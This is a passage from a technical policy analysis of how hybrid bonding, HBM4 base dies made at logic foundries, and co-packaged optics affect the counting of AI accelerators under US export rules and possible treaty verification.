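The MI355X total comes from ServeTheHome, and the MI455X figures come from AMD's 2026 white paper. The MI455X's HBM controllers are on the two cache dies beneath the compute dies. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reports that Nvidia does not stack its compute dies this way, even in the Rubin generation. Since Nvidia designs most AI chips, most accelerators of 2026 still have large dies that a foundry can recognise.

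Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators for large AI companies, is the other main user. Broadcom (2024) announced a platform for packages with more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 HBM stacks. The platform bonds dies face to face, with their wired sides touching. Broadcom claims this gives seven times as many signals per area as stacks in which signals have to pass through one of the dies.

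According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*, the largest interposer for this platform is about 4,719 square millimetres. That is too small to hold 6,000 square millimetres of silicon laid flat, so anyone who estimated the amount of logic from the package size would arrive at a figure well below the true one.

The first product on Broadcom's platform was Monaka, a server CPU for Fujitsu. Broadcom (2026) began shipping it in February and planned to ship accelerators from the second half of the year. According to Fujitsu (2024), Monaka has 144 cores and uses DDR5, ordinary server memory. Chips and Cheese's *Fujitsu's Monaka CPU* confirms that it does not support HBM. ServeTheHome (2026) reports from a chip conference that it also has a silicon interposer.

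Monaka therefore has stacked logic on an interposer, as an accelerator might, and only its lack of HBM distinguishes it from one. Intel's Clearwater Forest server CPU and AMD's desktop chips with extra cache also use hybrid bonding, so passing through a bonding line is poor evidence that a chip is an accelerator. Sales figures for stacked chips have the same limitation. According to Stocktwits' *Broadcom Ships First 2nm Chip Ahead of Crucial Q1 Earnings* (2026), a Broadcom executive told Reuters that the company expected to sell at least a million stacked chips by 2027, a total that presumably includes CPUs.

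### What a finished chip still reveals

The US area formula adds up the transistors on a package's advanced logic dies wherever they sit, so stacking does not lower the total. The MI300X's total is about five times the limit of 30 billion. Such totals are hard to check. AMD publishes one transistor count for the whole MI455X and withholds the size and transistor count of each die. A regulator applying the formula would need TSMC's records or would have to take a chip apart.

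Analysts can recognise a stacked chip by taking it apart. The listing for TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes a teardown that identified the process nodes, the layout of the dies, and how much of their area is logic, memory and external connections. Simply counting layers can mislead, because AMD also puts blank silicon into the package to strengthen it. Sectioning destroys the chip and takes specialist equipment, so analysts can use it to check a sample against a declared design but not to count the chips in a production run.

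X-rays leave the chip intact but probably show less. Silicon absorbs few X-rays, so solder and thick metal stand out much more. An image of an MI300X should show the HBM stacks and the microbumps under the I/O dies, which is enough to recognise an accelerator. The hybrid bonds contain no solder, so the image might not reveal the two layers of logic. This hardly matters for a treaty that counts chips, but an inspector applying a rule based on transistor counts could miss more than half of the transistors.

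### Bonding inside the HBM stack

HBM makers join their DRAM layers with microbumps, and for years the industry expected them to switch to hybrid bonding with HBM4, mainly to reduce height. JEDEC had limited an HBM package to 720 micrometres, and a 16-layer stack with microbumps would barely fit. Hybrid bonding removes the bumps and the gaps they leave between layers.

JEDEC then raised the height limit to 775 micrometres for HBM4. Tom's Hardware dates the decision to January 2026, but TechPowerUp relayed a report in March 2024 that the figure had been agreed. The extra 55 micrometres adds only 3.4 per layer in a 16-layer stack, but that was enough to keep using microbumps. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* quotes an industry specialist who expects hybrid bonding to gain ground with stacks of 18 or 20 layers, perhaps in HBM4E, the improved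 version of HBM4. Cost was another reason to wait, since microbumps can still handle HBM4's pad spacing of 10 micrometres.

The height limit may rise again. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) cites Korean reports that the change would start with HBM4E. DIGITIMES reports proposals from 825 to more than 900 micrometres, and a later TrendForce article mentions up to 1,000 for 20-layer HBM5. Each increase lets manufacturers keep using microbumps for longer. SK hynix plans to use its existing method for 16-layer HBM4, with hybrid bonding as a backup, and is testing 12-layer hybrid-bonded samples for later generations. Forecasts for the first commercial use of hybrid bonding in HBM range from 2027 to the end of the decade.

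The other argument for switching to hybrid bonding is better cooling, though the gain so far is modest. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports Samsung's comparison of hybrid bonding with its current method. Hybrid bonding lowered the stack's own resistance to heat flow by about 19%, but in a package with two GPU dies and eight stacks, the total resistance for the HBM fell by only 7.7% with liquid cooling and 3.5% with air. Samsung estimates that this would allow about 4% more power at the same temperature. Ahmad and colleagues consider 16-layer stacks manageable without hybrid bonding, but expect 20- and 24-layer stacks to need new approaches.

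If hybrid bonding does arrive, it will change the markers very little. The stack will still be a separate part that a memory maker sells and a packager places beside a processor. Its DRAM dies will still have through-silicon vias, so an inspector could tell the wafers from ordinary DRAM. Its bandwidth for a given area will stay far above the US threshold. The memory fab would lose one clue, the solder bumps on each face of the dies, and would have a polishing and bonding line instead.

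New factories may matter more to an inspector than hybrid bonding. SK hynix is building a $3.87 billion packaging plant in Indiana, due to start production in 2028, and Micron is building a $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore, with output expected around 2027. At a plant that mainly assembles HBM, an inspector could count finished stacks without first separating them from the company's other memory products.

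### DRAM bonded onto logic

AMD studied stacking memory on processors long before the MI300. One of its research designs for a supercomputer chip put four GPU dies, each at least about 100 square millimetres, on an active base die of more than 400 square millimetres. Each GPU die had an HBM stack on top. Smith and colleagues say AMD dropped the design because the assembly would have taken too long to develop and the chip would have produced more heat than the cooling of the time could remove. The MI300 stacks its logic dies but places the HBM beside them.

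Qualcomm's High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) avoids part of the heat problem by giving the logic under the memory less to do. The company's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) describes a compute die inside the memory package that does the operations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic, and sends only the results to a main accelerator. Generating text with a large model consists largely of such operations, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token (a word or part of a word).

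Accounts of the layout seem to conflict. Peddie, in *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*, describes DRAM bonded directly onto a logic die, and ServeTheHome (2026) likewise reports memory on top of compute tiles instead of HBM on an interposer. LaPedus places the DRAM stack and the AI chip side by side in a 2.5D package. All three could be right if the DRAM is stacked on its own small compute die, next to the main accelerator.

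Qualcomm claims 133 terabytes per second of effective memory bandwidth for each AI250 card, the first product with HBC. This figure is a design target, not a measured result. It refers to bandwidth inside the memory package, which the main processor cannot use, so it is not directly comparable with the 23.3 terabytes per second that the MI455X gets from its twelve HBM4 stacks.

The effect on the markers depends on how much computing designers move into the HBC stack. A main accelerator with HBC stacks beside it still has a recognisable layout, though the memory maker would no longer be selling HBM. HBC uses LPDDR, the type of DRAM in phones, and phones need so much of it that counting LPDDR wafers would not help identify accelerators. But Qualcomm also says the compute die can range from fixed functions to a full processor. A stack with a full processor could be a complete accelerator, with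 no HBM or interposer.

Memory makers are also working on stacking DRAM with logic dies. Kwon (2026) reports in the South Korean news article *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…'맞춤형 HBM'이 허문 반도체 경계* that SK hynix's US subsidiary began recruiting engineers in August to design logic dies for 3D-stacked DRAM jointly with US customers. In September the company presented a plan to make the DRAM's storage cells and the circuits that control them on separate processes and then connect them. It has not disclosed which foundry would make the logic. Samsung has a packaging method, SAINT-D, that stacks DRAM on a logic die, and has discussed a version of HBM4 without a separate base die.

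The wafers would still be recognisable to some extent, because DRAM intended for hybrid bonding has dense fields of copper pads that ordinary DRAM does not need. Vias are a less certain sign. A tall stack needs them, but a single DRAM layer bonded face to face with the logic could in principle have few or none. Such a die might then stay below the 3,000 vias in the US definition of advanced DRAM.

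The best place to recognise such a chip is the bonding line, where the logic and the DRAM come together, just as they did at the packager in 2023. It is unclear who would run that line. A foundry could buy DRAM wafers, or a memory maker could buy logic. If a Korean memory maker did the bonding, it would for the first time see the whole accelerator and know how many it had made, while TSMC might see only a wafer of modest logic dies.

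Hybrid bonding appeals to China as a way to become independent of imports. Tom's Hardware reports proposals to bond 14 nm logic to Chinese-made DRAM, with claims that the result could rival much newer GPUs. No Chinese foundry has shown mass production of hybrid-bonded logic and memory.

The proposals make some sense for running models, where memory bandwidth is often the limit, but less for training, which needs more arithmetic per byte. If a 14 nm process fits 30 million transistors on a square millimetre and a 5 nm-class process fits 140 million, a 14 nm chip needs nearly five times the area for the same circuit, and more power. Such a chip would still be hard to count from abroad. It would need no imported HBM, no TSMC wafers and possibly no interposer, so none of the foreign firms that can recognise accelerators today would handle it.

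### Does the US definition of HBM cover bonded DRAM?

The question matters in practice because Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that Qualcomm plans Chinese versions of its data-centre products, including HBC, designed to stay under US limits. The analysis below is a reading of the rules' text, not an interpretation by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. If the bandwidth between the DRAM and the die beneath it counts, HBC is far over the threshold. At 133 terabytes per second, a card's memory would have to cover 66,500 square millimetres to avoid exceeding the threshold, nearly the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. If only the bandwidth at the package's outer connections counts, HBC could fall below the threshold, because it is designed to send less data out. Bandwidth per unit area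 is therefore ambiguous for memory that does its own computing, though it is clear for an HBM stack, whose data all leaves through one interface.

A stack with a full processor under the DRAM would probably qualify for the exclusion for packages that mainly process data. It would then fall under the performance test, and might stay below the limits. A card that reads 133 trillion one-byte parameters per second and uses each once, for one multiplication and addition, would have a total processing performance of 2 × 133 × 8, or 2,128, less than half the main limit of 4,800. It would also need more than 665 square millimetres of advanced logic to avoid another paragraph, 3A090.b, which controls data-centre chips of this speed once they reach a processing performance of 3.2 per square millimetre. A real card would usually serve several users at once and need more arithmetic, so 2,128 is a minimum.

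On this reading, a chip could be very good at running large models and still escape both the bandwidth test and the performance test. A chip with DRAM bonded to large but slow logic may count as a processor and then fall below the control threshold because it has too little computing performance for its area. The 2026 ceiling on total DRAM bandwidth does not prevent this, because it only determines how the bureau reviews chips that already need a licence.

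The transistor limits have a similar weakness. If bonded DRAM does not count as HBM, a package that contains it gets the higher limit from 2027.

### Bonding machines as a place to count

If accelerators become harder to recognise from their parts, an inspector could instead track the bonding machines, which few firms make. The Dutch company Besi and the US company Applied Materials jointly sell Kinex, a system that prepares, bonds and measures dies in one line. Applied Materials owns a stake in Besi, and in March 2026 there were reports that Applied Materials and its US rival Lam Research were both interested in taking Besi over. The Austrian company EV Group makes wafer-to-wafer equipment and works with ASMPT on hybrid bonding. SK hynix is developing bonders with South Korea's Hanwha Semitech and is also buying integrated systems from Applied Materials and Besi, according to Counterpoint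 Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory*.

Public sales figures don't show how many hybrid bonding machines are installed. Analysts expected Besi's revenue from hybrid bonding to reach about €476 million in 2026, up from €36 million in 2023. Without prices and delivery records, those figures show only that the number of machines is growing fast. Toolmakers know where they delivered each machine, and a government could require them to report it.

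Counting hybrid bonders would give only a rough idea of how much stacked logic is being made. Besi rates its Chameo bonder at nearly 2,000 dies per hour. Each MI300X needs eight compute dies bonded, so one machine at full speed could bond the dies for about 250 MI300Xs an hour, or more than two million a year if it never stopped. A few undeclared bonders would be enough for a large secret programme, provided it could get the dies.

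The machines would be a much tighter constraint for HBM. An accelerator with twelve 16-layer stacks needs 192 bonded DRAM dies, so the same machine could bond enough dies for only about ten accelerators an hour, or roughly 90,000 a year. If HBM makers adopt hybrid bonding, the number of bonders would limit how many accelerators could be made, and an inspector could estimate that limit.

Hybrid bonders also have many other uses, and there is no public breakdown of machines by use. Wafer-to-wafer bonders are used mostly for image sensors and flash memory, both mass-market products. Manufacturers use die-to-wafer bonders for AMD's and Intel's CPUs as well as for accelerators, and they use similar bonds in optical engines. A register of die-to-wafer machines would therefore be shorter and more relevant than one of all hybrid bonders.

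It would leave out an important case, because a designer who makes the DRAM and logic dies the same size can join them wafer to wafer, on the type of equipment used for flash memory. YMTC already bonds flash wafers in China. To tell whether a line like that had switched to accelerators, an inspector would have to look at the wafers going into it.

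## From 2024: HBM4 base dies move to logic foundries

Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced every die of an HBM stack on their own DRAM lines. That changed for two of the three makers with HBM4, which reached customers in early 2026. SK hynix now buys its base dies from TSMC, and Samsung makes them at its own logic foundry. Micron still makes them on its own DRAM lines. Where a foundry makes the base die, it handles part of the memory before the stack is assembled, so the number of base-die wafers it produces gives an early estimate of how much HBM is coming.

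### Why the base die changed

The main change in HBM4 is a wider connection to the processor. A stack's bandwidth depends on how many data wires it has and how fast each one runs:

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = wires × gigabits per second per wire ÷ 8

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 wires. At 9.6 gigabits per second each, the top speed Samsung (2026) gives for that generation, they carry about 1,230 gigabytes per second. JEDEC's HBM4 standard has 2,048 wires at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or about 2,050 gigabytes per second in total. An HBM4 stack can therefore be about two-thirds faster even with slower wires.

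The base die has to connect all those wires to the DRAM above it and serve 32 channels instead of 16. Channels are sections of memory that a processor can use independently. A DRAM process is poorly suited to this because it is designed to pack in memory cells cheaply. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip-design conference, explain that a logic process has smaller transistors and more layers of metal wiring. Routing the wider interface on a DRAM process was close to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*.

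Speed and power use were also reasons to move to logic processes. TrendForce, citing Digital Daily, reports that the flat transistors of DRAM processes are slower, use more power and give poorer signals than a foundry's FinFETs, the main kind of non-planar transistor. Samsung cut the voltage of its data signals from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4. The energy needed to switch a wire rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so each signal should need about 54% less energy. This more than offsets the doubling in the number of wires, if they run at the same speed. TSMC claims that its base dies are up to twice as power-efficient as those of HBM3E, which is about what one would expect from the lower voltage.

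Samsung also used the logic process to improve testing. An HBM3E base die could run only a few fixed test patterns, but Samsung's HBM4 base die can issue any standard memory command at full speed. Ahmad and colleagues point out that engineers can use these commands to find faults during stacking and again after the memory has joined the processor. Better test records would help anyone counting stacks to separate real losses from missing parts.

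Micron's HBM4 is evidence that the switch was less necessary than these arguments make it seem. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Micron would keep making base dies on a DRAM process through HBM4, mainly because of cost. TweakTown's *Micron begins shipping industry's fastest HBM4 at 11Gbps* quotes Micron's description of the part as an "in-house advanced CMOS base die". This is compatible with TrendForce's report, because CMOS is the standard way of building circuits from transistors in both memory and logic chips.

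According to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026), Micron's stack runs at more than 11 gigabits per second per wire and delivers over 2.8 terabytes per second. That is well above JEDEC's standard but below Samsung's stated maximum of 3.3 terabytes per second. Micron reports power efficiency more than 20% better than its HBM3E, while Samsung reports a 40% improvement over its own older product. Because the baselines differ and Samsung also changed its DRAM process, the gap is only a rough sign of what a logic base die contributes. Still, a DRAM maker could evidently build a fast HBM4 stack without a foundry.

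### From the 2024 agreement to the first shipments

SK hynix (2024) announced on 18 April 2024 that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with TSMC. It planned to use TSMC's logic process for the HBM4 base die and to begin mass production in 2026. It said the logic process would fit more functions into a limited space and allow it to customise HBM for different buyers. The two companies also agreed to work on fitting SK hynix's HBM into TSMC's CoWoS packages.

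A month later, TSMC offered two versions of the base die, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024) reports. One used a cheaper 12 nm process and the other a 5 nm process, which needs 39% of the area for the same circuit. TSMC said it was working with all three memory makers, but only SK hynix ended up buying base dies for standard HBM4 from it.

JEDEC published the HBM4 standard on 16 April 2025. It allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies and up to 64 gigabytes per stack. It lets makers choose the manufacturing process, so three quite different base dies can all go into HBM4.

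Hsiao, in *Micron begins high-volume HBM4 shipments as supply stays tight and capex rises*, reports that Micron's chief financial officer told analysts on 11 February 2026 that the company was producing HBM4 in volume and shipping it to customers. Samsung announced mass production and commercial shipments on 12 February and called them an industry first. The announcements don't establish which company shipped paid orders first.

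SK hynix was the first to announce a foundry partner, and it showed its HBM4 at a TSMC event in April. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026) confirms that TSMC makes the base die on its 12 nm process. SK hynix was mass-producing HBM4 by the end of August, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026).

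### Three supply chains for one kind of memory

SK hynix's base die makes the longest trip. TSMC makes the wafers and SK hynix stacks DRAM on them. The finished stack then often goes back to TSMC, which places it beside a compute die. The companies have not named the fab that makes the base dies, but TSMC has no wafer fab in South Korea, where SK hynix does its HBM stacking. The base die therefore moves to another company in another country before stacking.

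TSMC has records of how many wafers it started and how many good dies it delivered. SK hynix has the invoices and knows how many of the dies became working stacks. Customs authorities should have a record of the shipment, though the customs category may be too broad to separate base dies from other chips.

Base dies are expensive enough that SK hynix has a commercial reason to count them carefully and is unlikely to lose track of many. TrendForce cites a Herald Business estimate that a TSMC base die could cost three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's DRAM dies. In a 12-layer stack, the base die would then account for 20 to 25% of the cost of the silicon. This fits fairly well with an earlier estimate that TSMC's dies could make up as much as 20% of the total production cost, because that total also includes stacking and testing.

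Samsung does all of this itself. Its foundry business makes the base die on a 4 nm process, and its memory business makes the DRAM and assembles the stack. If all the lines are in South Korea, the base die first crosses a border inside a finished stack on its way to a customer.

Micron has no separate foundry business and makes its base-die wafers alongside DRAM wafers in its own factories. The base-die wafers should be easy to identify there because they have no memory cells. Micron has DRAM fabs in the United States, Japan and Taiwan, so a base die may cross a border between two of its sites. That would leave a customs record, but no second company would have counted the dies.

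| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-die process | TSMC 12 nm | Samsung 4 nm | In-house, reportedly a DRAM process |
| Who counts base-die wafers | TSMC | Samsung's foundry business | Micron |
| Who counts finished stacks | SK hynix | Samsung's memory business | Micron |
| New company before stacking? | Yes | No | No |
| New country before stacking? | Yes, into South Korea | Probably not | Possibly |

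It is hard to tell from the maker of a base die which accelerator the stack will end up in. Micron designed its HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's HBM4 also reaches the speed Rubin needs. AMD describes Samsung's HBM4 as part of a collaboration covering systems with AMD's Instinct accelerators. Because these stacks follow a common standard, accelerator designers can buy from more than one maker, and memory makers can move stacks from one customer to another.

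### Does Samsung's chain leave fewer outside records?

Before stacking, Samsung does not sell its base dies to another company and probably does not export them, so an outsider has little to check. A government that relied on trade statistics or supplier invoices would learn less about Samsung's base dies than about SK hynix's.

The difference is smaller for finished stacks. Each stack has one base die. When Samsung sells a stack to an accelerator designer, the buyer and the packaging firm both have reasons to count it. If the buyer received 100,000 stacks, Samsung used at least 100,000 base dies. These records would reveal most of Samsung's normal output even if nobody outside the company saw a base-die wafer.

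They would not reveal production that Samsung left out of its declared sales. With SK hynix, an inspector could compare TSMC's deliveries with SK hynix's finished stacks, and the two companies would have to coordinate to hide a gap. Samsung would supply both figures itself, so they could match and still be false.

TrendForce reports that in its July 2026 earnings release Samsung attributed part of an improvement in its foundry business to demand from customers in the Americas for HBM base dies. This could mean that US companies ordered the dies themselves, or only that they ordered HBM containing them. If they ordered the dies, there would be an outside customer with its own records. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of dies, because Samsung can set the price when one of its businesses supplies another.

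An inspector with access to the factories might even find Samsung easier to check than SK hynix, because Samsung could trace a base die from the wafer to the finished stack on its own. The same check on SK hynix would require records from both SK hynix and its foundry. Samsung can also package accelerators. If it made a customer's compute die and packaged it with its own HBM4, the first record outside Samsung might be the sale of the complete accelerator.

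### Counting accelerators from base-die wafers

Base-die wafers are convenient for counting HBM stacks because each stack has one base die, however many DRAM layers it has. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, a teardown of an Nvidia server, found 12 DRAM dies on one base die in Micron's HBM3E. Counting stacks from DRAM dies requires knowing whether each stack has 8, 12 or 16 of them.

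A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a wafer:

gross dies per wafer = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 120 square millimetres, the formula gives 589 − 61, or about 528 dies. If every die worked and every accelerator had eight HBM4 stacks, one wafer would supply base dies for 66 accelerators.

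The area of 120 square millimetres is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against HBM3. Each 16-gigabyte stack in the H100 has eight DRAM dies of 16 gigabits. At 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, the density Patel and colleagues give for SK hynix's HBM3, each die covers 100 square millimetres, and the base die beneath has to be about as large. HBM4 has to fit in more wires and vias, so a somewhat larger base die is plausible. The wafer holds about 640 dies if each is 100 square millimetres, and about 449 if each is 140.

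The number of stacks per accelerator is better documented. The example accelerator in Tom's Hardware has eight HBM4 stacks, but AMD's MI455X has twelve, and TSMC planned its packaging for up to twelve. Changing only the stack count from eight to twelve reduces the estimate from 66 accelerators per wafer to 44.

Losses reduce it further. The table uses illustrative rates: 90% of the base dies work, 99% of the bonds in a 12-layer stack succeed, 10% of the stacks are spares, another 10% go into other products, and 5% of the finished packages fail. The makers' real rates are trade secrets.

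| Stage | Dies or stacks left | Accelerators with 8 stacks | Accelerators with 12 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole base dies on the wafer | 528 | 66 | 44 |
| After testing the base dies | 475 | 59 | 39 |
| After stacking | 421 | 52 | 35 |
| After spares and other uses | 337 | 42 | 28 |
| After packaging failures | – | 40 | 26 |

Uncertainty about the die area widens the range further. The estimate runs from 80 accelerators per wafer, with a 100-square-millimetre die, eight stacks per accelerator and no losses, down to 22, with a 140-square-millimetre die, twelve stacks and all the losses in the table. A foundry would know the area and its own yield exactly, so most of the remaining uncertainty would come from steps done elsewhere.

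The share of HBM4 that goes into products other than AI accelerators is especially hard to see from the foundry. JEDEC lists high-performance computing, high-end graphics cards and servers as uses alongside AI. Some supercomputer chips would count as AI accelerators, but a graphics card or a server CPU might not.

Spare dies cause a different problem, because base dies and DRAM do not always become available at the same rate. Ahmad and colleagues put the yield of Samsung's newest DRAM process at only about 50% in 2025, though it was improving. At that yield, a memory maker may run short of good DRAM while base dies accumulate. A high base-die count in one quarter could therefore mean more accelerators two quarters later, or only a larger stock of unused base dies.

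A dishonest maker could also hide dies by overstating its losses. If it reported a yield of 80% when the real figure was 90%, about 53 good dies per wafer would go uncounted, enough for six accelerators with eight stacks each. One million such accelerators need about 15,000 wafers before losses, and over that many wafers the maker could hide enough base dies for about 100,000 accelerators. An inspector would want to see the test results for each wafer and, ideally, the scrapped dies.

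The same million accelerators would need roughly 180,000 DRAM wafers if their stacks had 12 layers and the DRAM dies were the same size as the base dies. Base-die wafers are therefore much quicker to check, but anyone making HBM secretly would also have fewer of them to hide.

### Base dies under the US foundry rule

SK hynix's base die seems to fall under the foundry rule's presumption for both its process node and its non-planar transistors, because TSMC derived its 12 nm process from its 16 nm FinFET process. Samsung's 4 nm base die is well below the node limit. Micron's probably falls outside the rule if it uses the planar transistors of a DRAM process.

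It is less certain whether a base die counts as a "logic integrated circuit" for this purpose. The definition of the transistor total includes every advanced logic die "within the final package" but does not mention base dies. The best argument for including them is that the Bureau of Industry and Security's note on HBM calls the interface die under the memory a "logic integrated circuit".

The same note also supports the opposite view, that the base die is part of the memory and does not count. It refers to packages with "both HBM and logic integrated circuit", which suggests that the two are separate. The bureau wrote the definition when base dies still came from DRAM lines, so it had little reason to settle the question. The Semiconductor Industry Association did not raise the question in its comments on the foundry rule either, although the exemption the association wanted for chips with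 fewer than 10 billion transistors would have covered a 12 nm base die.

The rest of this analysis is an interpretation of the text and assumes that base dies count. The bureau has not stated this position.

If a 12 nm process fits 30 million transistors on a square millimetre, a base die of 120 square millimetres counts as 3.6 billion transistors. Eight such dies count as about 29 billion, just under the basic limit of 30 billion for a whole package. If Samsung's 4 nm process is as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process, its base die counts as about 9.2 billion, and four of them exceed the limit. The true numbers are probably much lower, because vias and signal circuits take up a lot of a base die, but the rule's area formula doesn't account for that.

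The extra transistors matter for medium-sized chips but not for large accelerators, whose compute dies are already far over the limit. A processor with 10 billion transistors and six HBM4 stacks would count as 31.6 billion with memory from SK hynix, about 65 billion with Samsung's and 10 billion with Micron's. Only the version with Micron's memory could pass by attestation. The packaging house would have to ask each memory maker how it produced the base die, because it cannot tell from a finished stack.

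The performance test has a similar problem, but here counting the base dies would help the exporter because they add to the area of advanced logic. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a compute die of 500 square millimetres has a performance density (TPP per square millimetre) of 4.6, above the 3A090.b threshold of 3.2. Counting the base dies of four SK hynix stacks would increase the area to 980 square millimetres and reduce the density to about 2.3, so the chip would no longer be covered.

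The chip would be no slower than before. It would remain controlled if it used Micron's memory, because planar base dies do not count towards the area. An exporter could still need a licence because the US government has also restricted certain companies' AI chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The bureau could easily close this gap by stating that HBM base dies do not count towards the area.

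#### Shipping a bare base die

The presumption also applies when TSMC sends base dies to SK hynix, before the HBM is assembled. The finished stack has a low transistor count, but TSMC cannot use the exemption for chips it packages itself because it does not assemble the stack. If the "final package" means the accelerator, TSMC may well do the packaging, but the transistor count is then far too high for the exemption. SK hynix's own attestation would not have been enough either, because the company was not on the January 2025 list of approved packaging firms.

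That leaves the designer's data sheet. SK hynix was not on the original list of approved designers, but as a South Korean company it can qualify as an authorised designer. A standard base die passes signals and runs tests but does none of the matrix arithmetic that the performance test measures, so SK hynix should easily be able to show that the die is below the limits.

The quarterly reports that foundries file on their sales to authorised designers are useful for counting chips. They cover chips that are "presumed to be" controlled, so on a literal reading TSMC should be including SK hynix's base dies. If it is, the US government already has a quarterly figure for the HBM4 base dies that SK hynix buys.

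It could soon lose that figure. SK hynix must apply for approved status to remain authorised after the Bureau of Industry and Security's deadline of 31 December 2026. If the bureau approved the company, the foundry would no longer have to report SK hynix's purchases, and those base dies would drop out of the reports.

Samsung's base dies may never appear in these government records. The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging house exports a chip or transfers it within a country, and handing a die from one Samsung business to another may not count as either. Samsung was also on the original list of approved packaging firms, so if the finished stack counts as the final package, Samsung could attest to the transistor count itself. Its in-house chain therefore probably leaves fewer government records as well as fewer commercial ones.

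The rule is more restrictive for a Chinese memory maker that wants TSMC to make its base dies. Since the November 2026 changes, a stack's low transistor count no longer helps a designer located in China. TSMC would need a licence, and other US restrictions on Chinese makers of advanced DRAM might block the order anyway. China could still try to make the dies at home, because 12 nm is far from the most advanced logic.

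### HBM output or accelerator output?

A base-die wafer is a good marker of HBM output. TSMC can hardly mistake it for another product, because SK hynix ordered it and the two companies developed it together. Wafer counts are also fairly easy to convert into stack counts if the foundry's yield and the maker's stacking losses are known. TSMC gains most from the change, because it already makes and packages most accelerators and now also has a count of SK hynix's future HBM4.

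The base-die wafer is a much weaker marker of accelerator output. A standard base die fits any product that takes HBM4, and the foundry that makes it may not know whether a stack will go into an accelerator with eight stacks, one with twelve or a graphics card. The packager still has to supply that information, as it did in 2023.

Foundry counts also leave out Micron's HBM4 and all HBM3E, because the memory makers produce those base dies on their own lines. Micron plans to move base die production to TSMC with the next version, HBM4E, which would bring those dies into the count.

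JEDEC has been preparing a related standard, SPHBM4, which puts the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a different base die so that the stack can sit on an ordinary package substrate. If accelerator designers adopted it, they might no longer need an interposer, and 2.5D packaging would become a less reliable marker of AI accelerators. Because the two kinds of memory differ in their base-die wafers but not their DRAM wafers, an inspector who counted only DRAM wafers could not tell them apart.

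The simplest way for a treaty to use the base-die count may be as an upper limit on how much hardware can be built. If the makers produced eight million HBM4 base dies in a year, with none left over from earlier years, designers could build at most one million accelerators with eight HBM4 stacks each. They could build two million with four stacks each, but each accelerator would have half the memory bandwidth unless the stacks were faster. The count therefore gives a more reliable limit on the total HBM4 supply than on the number of accelerators.

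## From 2025: optical engines inside the package

HBM base dies connect a processor to its memory. The links between processors are also changing, as chip firms have begun to move the parts that turn electrical signals into light from plug-in modules into the chip package. This design, called co-packaged optics, brings new suppliers into the supply chain, and some of them might be able to help count accelerators.

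As of December 2026, the co-packaged optics that companies have shipped are in network switches, which pass data between servers, so a count of optical engines would mostly be a count of switches. Switches accompany accelerators in a data centre, but an accelerator that will be connected to an optical network looks the same at the factory as any other.

### From plug-in modules to optical engines

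AI data centres need a lot of fibre because their switches are far from the servers. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that older data centres had a switch in every rack, close enough to the servers for copper cables. AI data centres move that switch to the end of the row, so both the links from servers to switches and the links between switches need fibre.

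With plug-in modules, a signal leaves the switch and reaches the next device in five steps:

1. The switch chip sends the data as electrical pulses, at 200 gigabits per second on each lane.
2. The pulses cross the package, the circuit board and a connector to reach a module at the front of the switch.
3. A signal processor in the module repairs the distorted pulses.
4. A modulator imprints the data on light from the module's own laser, and the light leaves through a fibre.
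5. At the other end, a photodiode turns the light back into an electrical signal.

Most of the trouble comes from the second step. Nvidia puts the electrical loss at up to 22 decibels with plug-in modules and about 4 with co-packaged optics, where the fibre runs to an optical engine right beside the switch chip. An optical engine is a photonic die, which handles the light, joined to an electronic die, which drives it. Decibels convert to a fraction like this:

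share of signal power that arrives = 10^(−loss in decibels ÷ 10)

At 22 decibels of loss, about 0.6% of the signal power arrives, and at 4 decibels about 40% does, or 63 times as much. NVIDIA calls this 63 times better signal integrity, but the figure is a ratio of signal power, so it doesn't mean 63 times fewer errors.

With so little loss, the link no longer needs the signal processor, and removing it is the main source of the power saving. Nvidia's current figures for its Ethernet switches are 25 watts per port with plug-in modules and 5 watts with co-packaged optics. Its earlier figures were 30 and 9 watts, a proportionally smaller saving. Both sets are the seller's own numbers, and the baseline changed between them, but both show a large saving.

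The laser stays outside the package, in a separate module that technicians can replace. Each laser now serves four lanes instead of one.

### TSMC's COUPE platform

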